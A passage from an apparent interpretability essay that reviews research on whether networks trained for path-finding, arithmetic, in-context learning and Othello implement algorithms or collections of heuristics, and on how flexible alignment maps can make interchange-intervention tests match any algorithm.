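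The ignored variable would also pass every swap among the 32 inputs that the Y side settles, since none of these swaps should change anything, and this gives it a coverage of 50%. A second ignored variable could take the 16 remaining inputs that share one of its two values, bringing the coverage to 75%. The researchers report the same figures for their best single candidates and for the first pair, so coverage alone cannot show whether GPT-2 uses those variables. The 88% is better evidence, because two ignored variables with one group each could not reach it. The addition task is also a harder test, since an ignored variable for X + Y could pass every swap on at most 100 of the 1,000 inputs, those where X + Y is 11.

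### A network that searches on short paths and guesses on long ones

Nobody has yet applied this method to a path-finding network, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a network like the one Brinkmann and colleagues trained runs backward chaining when the goal is at most five edges from the root, and otherwise only checks which of the root's children are leaves. An experimenter generates 1,000 trees that share a root and its two children, half with a near goal and half with a distant one. One candidate model is backward chaining, with a variable for the goal's parent. The other is the leaf check, with a variable for which of the two children are leaves. The trivial model's only variable is the answer.

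The 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs, so testing each candidate takes 999,000 swaps, two per pair. With a high minimum IIA, backward chaining should cover the 500 trees with near goals. The leaf check should cover most of the others, but not those where neither child is a leaf. If it covers 400 of the other 500, the combined model has a strength of 90%, compared with 50% for backward chaining alone. The experimenter would also learn something about how the network behaves on distant goals.

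This would be harder in real networks. In the two GPT-2 tasks, every candidate gives the right answer on every input, and they differ only in their intermediate steps. A heuristic is sometimes wrong, so a combined model that includes one has to reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct moves. The combined model also assigns each input to exactly one algorithm, but Brinkmann and colleagues found that on long paths the last layers use both partial paths and information about leaves. If both affect the same prediction, swaps may fail for each candidate separately. The procedure would then assign the input to the trivial model, even though the experimenter had guessed both mechanisms correctly.

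### Swaps between groups, new inputs and the switch

The IIA of a combined model includes a swap only if the base and source belong to the same algorithm's group. With two groups of equal size, this leaves out about half of all swaps, and with four it leaves out about three quarters. So the more algorithms a combined model contains, the less of the network's behaviour its score reflects.

Some of the missing swaps would be a good test. In the addition example, with 2 + 5 + 4 as the base and 5 + 6 + 7 as the source, the variable for Y + Z holds 13 on the source. According to the combined model, the network does not use that variable on the base, so the answer should still be 11 after the swap. If it changes to 2 + 13 = 15, the network uses Y + Z on this input too, and the assignment is wrong. Swapping the variable for X + Y is less useful. It has no value on the source, so the combined model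 has no number to put into the base and makes no clear prediction.

The method also uses the same swaps to choose the groups and to score them. The evaluation graphs contain all 1,000 addition problems or all 64 Boolean expressions, and Pîslar and colleagues report no results on held-out inputs. They trained the alignments for the Boolean task on 4,096 pairs, the number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs can form. The coverage figures are therefore open to the same objection as the perfect sets, because they measure only how well a combined model can fit the swaps used to choose the groups.

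This may not matter much for small tasks, because there are no other inputs to predict. But in a path-finding task, any evaluation graph could contain only a tiny fraction of the possible trees. Predicting which algorithm the network uses on a new tree requires a rule, and the procedure produces only lists. The split by the size of X in the invented example is such a rule, but the researchers do not report a similar one for the groups they found.

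The groups also don't show what makes the network switch algorithms. The combined model contains a condition, "if the input is in this group, use this algorithm", but the alignment does not pair that condition with anything in the network. An experimenter could test for a switch by looking for activity that differs between the groups and swapping it. If a base with a near goal receives that activity from a source with a distant goal, the network should stop searching and check for leaves. Without such a test, the condition is part of the description but may not correspond to anything in the network.

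### Several algorithms behind every answer

A network might also combine several algorithms in each answer, weighting their contributions, rather than switch between them. For example, look-ahead and general preferences might both raise the score of a move in a chess network. Researchers have studied such mixtures most closely in work on in-context learning, where a network picks up a task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed.

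In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to continue sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random between states, here ten, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has its own table of these probabilities. The researchers used between 4 and 2,048 chains, and each training sequence came from one of them.

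The network can predict the next state in two sensible ways. It can predict directly from counts of what has happened in the sequence so far. If state 3 has followed state 7 in 12 of 40 cases, it gives state 3 a probability of about 30% after the next 7. Or it can use the counts to recognise which training chain produced the sequence, and predict from its memorised table for that chain. Either method can use counts of single states or of transitions between states, which makes four algorithms. Recognition works better on the training chains, but predicting directly from transition counts also works on new ones.

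Park and colleagues modelled the network's predictions as a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions:

$$p_{\text{network}}(x) \approx \sum_{a} w_a\, p_a(x), \qquad w_a \ge 0, \quad \sum_a w_a = 1$$

Here *x* is the sequence so far, and *p<sub>a</sub>* is the prediction of algorithm *a*. The weights are the same for all sequences but can change during training. The fit was close to perfect at almost every stage, but slightly worse when one algorithm was taking over from another, which is when there is the most for a mixture to explain.

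A mixture with four fitted weights might describe almost any network, so the researchers also tried four arbitrary algorithms, such as one that always predicts state 0. The weights on these algorithms hardly changed during training, and they were near zero when the four real algorithms were included in the fit. In a network trained on 64 chains, transition counting emerged suddenly, and after about 1,000 training steps, recognition slowly began to replace it. Using weights fitted only on the training chains, the researchers could predict how performance on new chains would first improve and then decline.

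A close fit to a fixed average is evidence that the network blends the algorithms on each input instead of switching between them, but only where the algorithms disagree. Suppose one algorithm gives the next state a probability of 80% and another gives it 40%. A network that blends them equally always gives 60%. A network that uses each of them on half of the inputs gives 80% or 40%, so a fixed average is off by 20 percentage points every time. On a long sequence from a training chain, the counts come close to the memorised table, so the two methods make nearly the same prediction. They disagree more on new chains, where the network always did slightly better than the fixed weights predicted. Park and colleagues suggest that the network may rely more on recognition when a sequence comes from a familiar chain, in which case the weights would depend on the input.

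### What sets the weights

A list of weights is no more of an explanation than a list of inputs, unless something predicts them. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, derive them from a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They consider two predictors. The memorising predictor *M* assumes that the current task is one of the *D* training tasks, and the generalising predictor *G* assumes only that it is of the same general kind. After *N* training steps, the network's prediction should be

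$$p = \sigma(\eta)\,M + \big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,G, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

The function *σ* turns *η* into a weight between 0 and 1. *ΔL* is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss on the training tasks, and *ΔK<sup>β</sup>* is the penalty for its greater complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the advantage in loss, so the simpler generalising predictor gets most of the weight. As *N* grows, the advantage counts for more, and the weight shifts to the memorising predictor. This shift comes later when there are more tasks, because there is more to memorise.

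The formula has three free parameters, *α*, *β* and *γ*. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them once for each set of 11 training runs, and tested the formula on many variations of three kinds of task. It explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions on linear regression, matched 92% of their answers on a classification task, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their predictions on a simpler version of the Markov task.

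They take this predictive success as evidence that their account is faithful. But they compared only outputs, and only on tasks from training, without examining the networks' weights or activity. A single mechanism that gradually changes from generalising to memorising could produce the same outputs as two mechanisms whose balance shifts.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found separate circuits for counting transitions and recognising chains in networks trained on the Markov task. To count transitions, the second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off which states followed them. To recognise a chain, it averages information about all the transitions in the sequence into one vector, which a later component combines with the current state to make the prediction. When the researchers took this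 vector from a sequence produced by one chain and put it into a run on a sequence from another, the network predicted according to the first chain's table. This interchange intervention supports the claim that later parts of the network use the vector to identify the chain.

Their results also suggest that a lasting mixture is not the usual outcome. In 64 training runs that used 94 chains and differed only in random seed, the network either learned to count transitions early or had still not done so after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues explain this as competition between two circuits. If the output is a weighted sum of the two, training gives more weight to the one that currently predicts better. That circuit then receives more of the training signal, so a small head start can decide the outcome even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better. When the researchers slowed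 learning in the transition-counting circuit, it needed about twice as many chains to dominate. The weight helps to explain training, but they did not locate a component that carries it in the trained network.

### Testing a weighted mixture with swaps

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) bring the two kinds of mixture together in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They build on the combined models of Pîslar and colleagues, but let all the algorithms act on every input. They study how language models answer questions such as "What does Tim love?" after a text like "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea."

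The researchers consider three mechanisms. The positional mechanism stores the answer's position, the fourth clause. The lexical mechanism stores the name Tim and uses it to find the clause. The reflexive mechanism holds a pointer directly to the word "tea". All three lead to the same answer, so the researchers designed swaps that separate them. For the text above, a suitable source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Ann love?". After the swap, the positional mechanism points to the second clause, which in the base gives "jam". The lexical mechanism finds Ann's clause in the base and gives "ale". The reflexive mechanism points to "pie". If the swap has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

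In texts with 20 clauses, the positional mechanism dominated when it pointed to the first or last clauses. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring clauses, as if the model knew the position only roughly. The combined model therefore gives clause *i* the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i=i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i=i_R]$$

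where *i<sub>P</sub>*, *i<sub>L</sub>* and *i<sub>R</sub>* are the clauses to which the three mechanisms point. The positional term is a bell curve, which is wider in the middle of the text. The other two terms add a fixed amount to a single clause, and their weights depend on where that clause is.

The researchers fitted the weights on 70% of the 8,000 combinations of the three clauses and tested them on combinations held back from the fitting. For Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, the combined model's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with only an exact positional mechanism scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every clause the same probability. The swaps produced a similar pattern in nine language models with up to 72 billion parameters.

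Removing one mechanism at a time also gave a result consistent with the order in which these models process text. In "Ann loves pie", the model processes "Ann" before "pie", so it cannot store "pie" with "Ann" for a later question about who loves pie. The lexical mechanism should therefore help little when the answer comes first in its clause. In a task with three items per clause, removing it lowered the similarity only from 0.95 to 0.94 when the answer came first, but from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer came last.

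This study avoids several weaknesses of the method that assigns each input to one algorithm. It scores swaps on which the mechanisms disagree, it uses held-out data, and its weights depend on positions visible in the text. But the result for each of the 8,000 combinations is an average over 150 swaps. If the average probability of "jam" is 60%, the model may have given it 60% on every swap, or nearly 100% on some and nearly 0% on others. To tell whether the model blends the mechanisms or switches between them, one would have to compare the predictions on individual swaps.

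IIA would not settle this either, because it measures only whether the final answer matches. A path-finding network might give backward chaining a weight of 0.7 and a heuristic a weight of 0.3, with each putting all of its probability on one child of the root. Backward chaining then always determines the most probable answer, so swaps of the goal's parent always succeed and IIA is 100%, although the heuristic contributes to every prediction. If the heuristic's weight rises smoothly with the length of the path, IIA stays at 100% until that weight passes 0.5 and then falls sharply. An experimenter who looked only at IIA would conclude that the network switches algorithms at a certain path length, whereas the probabilities would show the balance changing smoothly as paths get longer.

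The algorithms in these weighted mixtures count, recognise a stored chain, or look up a word, and none of them is a search algorithm. A mixture made only of heuristics could also fit a path-finding network closely, so a good fit would not show that the network uses search.

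## The view that the network has only a collection of heuristics

The network may contain only a large number of narrow rules, with no algorithm. Each rule covers some of the inputs and shifts the answer slightly, and these shifts usually add up to the answer an algorithm would give. The best evidence for this view comes from language models that do arithmetic and from a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

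### How a language model subtracts 68 from 226

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Children learn to subtract digit by digit, borrowing where necessary. That method suits the models less well, because they read each number in these prompts as a single token.

The researchers used activation patching between unrelated prompts, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, the main model in the study, only a few attention heads mattered. These heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position of the prompt, where the second half of the model's 32 layers produces the answer. The researchers then held everything outside this circuit at its average activity. On a scale where 0 is the result of averaging every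 component and 1 is the intact model, the circuit scored 0.96.

That score shows only where the computation happens, so to learn how it works, Nikankin and colleagues examined single neurons, the units in each layer that process one position at a time. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep the score high. For each of these, they plotted the pairs of numbers that activate it and checked which answers it promotes. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the model's scores for the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when the result ends in a certain digit, or when the two numbers are equal.

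A few such rules can together single out 158 as the answer to "226 − 68 =", even if each rule alone favours other numbers as well. Only three numbers between 150 and 180 end in 8, and of those only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

The researchers drew up a list of rule types by eye, mainly ranges, remainders and digit patterns, and sorted the neurons by having a program compare each one with each rule. If a rule covers 1,000 prompts, for example, the program takes the 1,000 prompts on which the neuron has the strongest effect and checks whether at least 60% of them fit the rule. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator follow at least one rule. The standard is lenient because up to 40% of those prompts can break the rule and the program tries many ranges and remainders.

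The removal experiments are therefore more important. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts covered by that type's rule fell by an average of 29%, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. In a second experiment, they chose the neurons separately for each prompt, from all the rules that apply to it. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, a much larger drop than switching off the same number of random heuristic neurons caused. This was true at every stage of training they examined, so the rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm.

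The rules explain the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on prompts where too few rules apply, but the prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly weaker on the prompts it got wrong. So knowing which rules apply to a prompt is not enough to predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

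The account also doesn't explain how the network works out whether a rule's condition holds. A neuron can respond to "the result is between 150 and 180" only if it receives information about both numbers and combines it in the right way, but the rule describes only when the neuron is active.

### The sum behind the rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fill part of this gap. They studied three models, including two of those that Nikankin and colleagues used, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. In all three, the activity for a number *a* fits a curve with one straight component and four circular ones:

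$$h(a) = C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\big]_{T=2,5,10,100}$$

Here *C* is a matrix that maps the nine resulting values into the network's much larger space. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 8, 18 and 28 share one point, 288 degrees from the start. To add 6 and 8, a network can add their angles. The angle for 6 is 216 degrees, and 216 + 288 = 504 degrees, which is the same direction as 144 degrees, the point for 4, the last digit of 14. In the same way, the circle with period 2 gives whether the sum is odd or even, and the larger circle and the straight component give its rough size.

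Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the curve by patching it into one of the models, GPT-J, in place of the real activity. The real activity raised the correct answer's score by 8.34, the fitted curve by 7.21, and a polynomial with as many terms by 3.09. A curve fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit anything. They also described the most important neurons as sums of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. These descriptions kept about 75% of the real neurons' performance.

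The waves and the rules may well describe the same neurons. A wave with period 10 in *a* + *b* peaks whenever the sum ends in a particular digit, so the sorting program could label a neuron that follows this wave "the result ends in 8". But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the curves for *a* and *b* into the curve for *a* + *b*. They also found a weaker fit in Llama 3.1 8B, and say that adding angles may be only one of several methods the models use.

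In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence against a mere collection of rules, because they used interchange interventions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Although the model represents the months in a circle, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 into February, rather than counting around the circle.

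Using distributed alignment search, the researchers found the month and the offset in the activity just before the neurons of layer 18 (IIA above 95%) and the answer just after them (IIA of 100%). They then swapped activity between tasks. Activity from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to questions about other months, about as reliably as it handles months normally. In the other direction, activity from the August question made the model complete an addition prompt with 14, or sometimes 114. Answers of these two kinds made up over 60% of cases. Even when the model gave the wrong month, as it does for "twenty months after October", the swap produced the correct sum, 30, in 63% of cases.

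If the model had separate rules for months and for numbers, there would be no reason to expect any of this. The model computes a sum, and later layers use that sum whatever the question was about. Within layer 18, however, the mechanism again resembles the one Nikankin and colleagues describe. 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer, do most of the adding, in groups that respond to sums with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer only cut it to 86%. Two of the 28 respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model spreads its probability to neighbouring numbers. Each neuron looks like a heuristic, but together they compute one variable of a two-step algorithm. The researchers studied only one model, and did not trace how it converts 14 to February.

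### Narrow rules on an Othello board

In Othello, a player encloses a straight line of the opponent's pieces between a new piece and another of her own, and the enclosed pieces change colour. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of random games, without being shown a board. Earlier researchers had found that it first computes the state of the board and then uses this to find the legal moves.

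In 2024, four researchers proposed in an interim report that Othello-GPT does both with a collection of independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 hold pieces, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is often right but not always, and later layers correct the errors. Across many games, the network's estimate of a square's colour switches back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if fallible rules were outweighing one another.

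The evidence on legal moves is more systematic. The team counted 1,036 patterns of pieces that can make a move legal. For 75% of them, they found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detects the pattern almost perfectly. Switching off such a neuron usually has a small effect. In layers 3 to 6, it lowers the probability of the move by about 1.5% on average. The team called the bag of heuristics their best guess and said they could not rule out that the network had also learned a single succinct algorithm.

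In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted each neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees closely matched 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The researchers then switched off all the neurons that respond to one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of that move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. So the neurons do what their rules describe, but the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in the other two thirds of cases, and Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also contribute.

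Maar (2025), in *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model*, tested rules for working out which pieces change colour. He matched neurons to rules such as "one piece lies between the new piece and C2, along this diagonal". For each move, he kept only the neurons whose rules applied and held the others at their average activity. If the network used these rules, the right pieces should still have changed colour. But it did no better than when he held every neuron at its average, except in later layers, where he kept far more neurons. Maar calls this mild evidence against the bag of heuristics, since he tested one specific set of rules and may have made a programming error. The test would also fail if the network used these rules but relied on neurons outside the set to correct them.

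Maar also found that attention heads copy each square's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to those where the piece changed colour. This mechanism doesn't look like a set of local rules. This simple description of it predicted the colours after the attention step with 82% accuracy.

### When a list of rules is an algorithm

All 1,036 patterns follow from one rule, which requires an unbroken line of opposing pieces that starts next to the empty square and ends at one of the player's own pieces. This gives 42 patterns for each of the 16 rows and columns, and 364 for the diagonals. (The total includes patterns for the four central squares, which are occupied from the start.) A programmer would write the rule as a loop over squares, directions and lengths. A machine that ran every pass of the loop at once would contain 1,036 separate checks, and anyone who inspected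 them one by one would see only a collection of rules.

Addition can look like this too. To add two binary numbers, one needs to know which positions receive a carry. If *a<sub>k</sub>* and *b<sub>k</sub>* are the digits in position *k*, counting from 0 on the right, position *i* receives a carry exactly when

$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i}\Big(a_j \wedge b_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i}(a_k \vee b_k)\Big)$$

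In words, some position *j* further right has two 1s, and every position between *j* and *i* has at least one 1. For eight-digit numbers, this gives 36 conditions, each involving a few digits, and a circuit can check them all at the same time. The circuit never moves a carry from one column to the next, but it always gives the same result as a procedure that does.

Circuit complexity, the branch of theory that studies such circuits, uses the concept of uniformity to distinguish an algorithm from an arbitrary list. A circuit takes inputs of one fixed size, so an algorithm that works for every size corresponds to a family of circuits, one per size. The family is uniform if a single program, given the size, can write out the circuit. Without this requirement, the circuits could have nothing in common. Someone could even build the answers into each circuit, and the family would then "solve" problems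 that no program can solve. The carry conditions are uniform because the formula produces them for numbers of any length.

A trained network is a single circuit, so the criterion doesn't apply to it directly. But one can still ask whether a description much shorter than the list generates the network's rules and also predicts the rules in networks trained on other sizes. This test needs some limit on the generating program. Otherwise every trained network would pass, because the training code is itself a short program that produces a network for any size. Complexity theorists usually restrict the generating program's time or memory so that it can't do the circuit's work in advance, and a similar restriction would exclude training.

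*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) comes close to such a test. It studies networks that add two numbers and start again from 0 at some number *n*, as a clock does at 12. Earlier researchers had found what looked like different methods across networks, and sometimes within one network. McCracken and colleagues show that one template covers them. In this template, a network uses a few randomly chosen frequencies, their number proportional to the logarithm of *n*, and for each frequency it has neurons that respond when the answer falls in one part of a circle. The correct answer is the one consistent with all these neurons' responses. When the researchers varied *n* over several orders of magnitude, the number of frequencies in the trained networks grew with its logarithm, as predicted. They compare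 the template to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a linked list or a queue.

For Othello-GPT, the equivalent would be to train networks on boards of different sizes. On a six-by-six board, the sentence about lines of pieces covers 360 patterns, and one could check whether the network has a neuron for each. It might not, since the original network has no near-perfect neuron in layers 4 to 6 for a quarter of the patterns for its board. If the patterns without such a neuron follow no rule, an accurate description has to list them and soon becomes long.

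### Rules that vote and rules that form a chain

Addition and checking legal moves don't require working through a series of possible moves, so neither is search. Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic task also has far fewer cases than Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finding task. It uses numbers up to 300, which gives about 90,000 pairs for each operator, and a few thousand neurons can cover those with overlapping rules. The path-finding task has far too many possible trees for any list of rules about whole trees to cover.

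Yet backward chaining also breaks up into narrow rules. One of them is "if you are looking for the parent of 4 and there is an edge from 2 to 4, look for the parent of 2 next". With 16 nodes there are 240 such rules, one for each ordered pair. Someone who studied a deduction head one pair at a time could list all 240 without noticing a search. They add up to a search because the result of each rule determines which rule applies next. In the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe, the order doesn't matter, and most rules contribute to the same answer. So whether a network searches depends on whether its rules form a chain, not on how narrow they are.

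Switching neurons off is a poor way to test whether rules form a chain, because accuracy falls whether the neurons contribute to the answer separately or carry an intermediate result. An interchange intervention, which replaces the activation at one node with its value from a different input, is a better test. If the rules form a chain, the replacement should change every later step in a predictable way. The swaps between months and sums are a test of this kind, for a chain with only two steps.

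A rule that looks crude may also depend on a longer computation. *MINAR* (2026) describes a network that learned to compute the shortest distance to each node of a graph and whether the node can be reached. The intended method for the second task was breadth-first search, but the network instead compares its distance estimate with a threshold, which gave the right answer on every test case. The comparison alone is a one-line heuristic, but unlike the leaf check in Brinkmann and colleagues' network, it uses the result of a longer computation, the distance estimate.

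### Path-finding without a search

*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a network that finds paths without an apparent search. The researchers trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes, and the transformers were 99.42% accurate on unseen graphs. The first layer gives each edge a position on a kind of map, where closely connected edges lie near each other. The second layer looks up the edges at the current node and at the goal, and the network appears to choose the next edge by its distance from the goal on this map. The researchers wrote this procedure as an ordinary program, and it found the shortest path 99.32% of the time. They found no sign that the network used the usual methods, which build long paths out of shorter ones.

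This is a heuristic, because it estimates which step is best without working through the ones that follow. But it is a single rule for all graphs, not a collection. Accuracy on paths of three, four and more nodes improved at the same time during training, which fits this. The similar scores are weaker evidence, because any two methods with these scores must both be right on at least 98.7% of the test paths, however differently they work. Comparing their mistakes would be more informative, as would swapping positions on the map to see whether the network changes its path.

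Some tasks exclude the simplest heuristics by design. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), several identical branches leave a starting node, and a language model must name the first node on the branch that contains the goal. Because the branches are identical, neither their length nor the number of connections at a node helps. But the model could still solve the task with a map like the one Cohen and colleagues describe, since the first node on the correct branch is closer to the goal than the first node on any other. Success would therefore rule out local rules but would not prove that the model searches.

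*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports a simple heuristic and a map in the same network. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on walks through four-by-four grids. One version only had to predict valid next steps in random walks. After two or three steps, it tends to reverse the last one, which is always valid. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 71% at around 11 steps, then recovers to more than 96% beyond 30, where it has almost stopped reversing. The researchers erased the network's record of past directions at different layers to find out how long it depended on that record. For a step out and back, it no longer did after the first two layers. For longer loops, erasing the record early made the network fail completely, but erasing it from layer 8 onwards caused no errors, by which point the network had stored its position.

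Another version learned to produce shortest paths. It was always right on grids and walks like those in training, but found only 3.6% of the paths straight across a five-by-five grid. It also kept relying on the record of directions through all 12 layers. So this version fits the heuristic view better than the one that only had to wander, even though its task required planning. Baumgartner and colleagues have not worked out which rules it uses.

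Large language models also show some evidence of planning. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it represents candidate rhyme words at the end of the first line, before it starts the second. Rules that picked each word by looking only at the preceding words would not need to represent these candidates. But a network can represent a goal without working through the steps that lead to it.

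Models that write out their reasoning can search in the text they write. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports near-optimal plans for restacking blocks and for the same kind of problem posed as an abstract graph, where memorised tricks about stacking should not help. The written reasoning grows in proportion to the number of steps, which suggests a step-by-step search more than an instant lookup on an internal map. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), models that can read images solve mazes by turning the picture into a text grid and listing paths one step at a time. They fail when the path is too long for the amount of text they may write.

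In such cases the chain is in the text, and heuristics might be enough for a single pass through the network, which only has to choose what to write next. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up, if its first layer is fixed and the training examples are suitable. Each further layer can double the distance the transformer checks before a move. However, the paper says that large trained models appear to search only approximately, guided by heuristics. A model could then search over a page of reasoning while using only a collection of heuristics within each pass, and an interchange test on a single pass would miss the search.

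## The view that a match with an algorithm can be empty

An interchange test can also indicate a search that the network doesn't perform. The experimenter chooses the alignment, and often trains it to make swaps succeed. With enough freedom in that choice, a high score may reflect only the alignment and not provide the evidence about the network that the earlier views assume.

### Any algorithm in any network

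Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Any function can serve as the alignment map, the recoding applied before a swap, as long as it is reversible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that if every reversible map is allowed, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof covers only swaps that use values from real runs, and makes five assumptions:

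1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activity that makes the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
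5. The network answers every input correctly.

These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail, because in some language models no internal activity can make certain words the most probable, but this seems rare.

The five-node tree shows how the proof works. Suppose a layer has two units, and we choose a map that turns its activity into (4, 4) when the goal is 4 and (5, 5) when the goal is 5. Each coordinate alone identifies the input, so it determines the goal's parent, which is 2 for goal 4 and 3 for goal 5. If the first coordinate stands for the parent, replacing its value in the base (goal 4) with its value in the source (goal 5) gives (5, 4).

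No input produces this pair, so the experimenter can choose which activity represents it. Backward chaining predicts the answer 3, so the experimenter picks an unused activity that makes the network answer 3. The experimenter likewise assigns (4, 5) an activity that makes the network answer 2. All the swaps now succeed, whatever the network does with its inputs in ordinary runs.

The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. There are always enough distinct numbers to label the inputs and enough unused activities for each answer, because there are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers. The map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's prediction for every swap, and the network only has to turn the chosen activity into an answer.

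The fifth assumption matters only when a swap changes nothing, for example when base and source are the same input. The map then returns the original activity, so the network gives its usual answer. Any other swap produces a new combination, and the map can make the result correct even if the network gets both inputs wrong.

The construction would work equally well for any other algorithm that gives the right answers. Sutter and colleagues point out that earlier work had already aligned several algorithms with one network, and one algorithm with several parts of the same network. In those cases, one of the matches could still be the right one, and a further test might identify it. The theorem is more worrying because it guarantees a perfect match even for an algorithm that has nothing to do with how the network works.

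### A perfect score for untrained models

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small reversible neural networks to serve as alignment maps. They tested these maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right continuation is "Juana".

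The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then returns the other person's name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the researchers could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the IIA was 100% for untrained models with random weights. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues think this may be because their activity had become less varied, which makes it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

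The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA from the start of training to the end, so its score did not show whether the model could solve the task. The score of a linear map (here, a rotation that may include a reflection) roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

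The researchers also repeated the earlier experiment in which a small network judges whether two pairs of objects are alike. With linear maps, the IIA for the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, as if the two intermediate results were no longer separately available there. With a more flexible map, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the test no longer showed where the network keeps these results. Even for networks with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of more than 80%, compared with about 50% by chance.

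Flexible maps did not always succeed. For an algorithm whose intermediate variable is a copy of the first object, the IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers think their maps were too small, since the network does seem to retain the object's identity. The IIA was also low when the people in the test sentences had names that did not occur in the map's training data. The maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so they had learned more than a list of individual swaps, but not a general way to identify who is giving something to whom.

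### Making a verb depend on gender

One might conclude that experimenters should use only rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that this doesn't solve the problem.

Their example is a language model that continues "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". English verbs agree with the subject in number but not in gender, so changing the subject's gender should not turn "is" into "are". If we add a unit to the model that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones and has no outgoing connections, the model behaves exactly as before, because nothing can depend on the new unit.

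Suppose the model also has a direction that controls the verb. The model writes "are" if the activity along this direction is above 0 and "is" if it is below 0. Both sentences have singular subjects, so let the activity be −0.5 for both. With gender first and number second, the man's sentence is at (−1, −0.5) and the woman's is at (1, −0.5).

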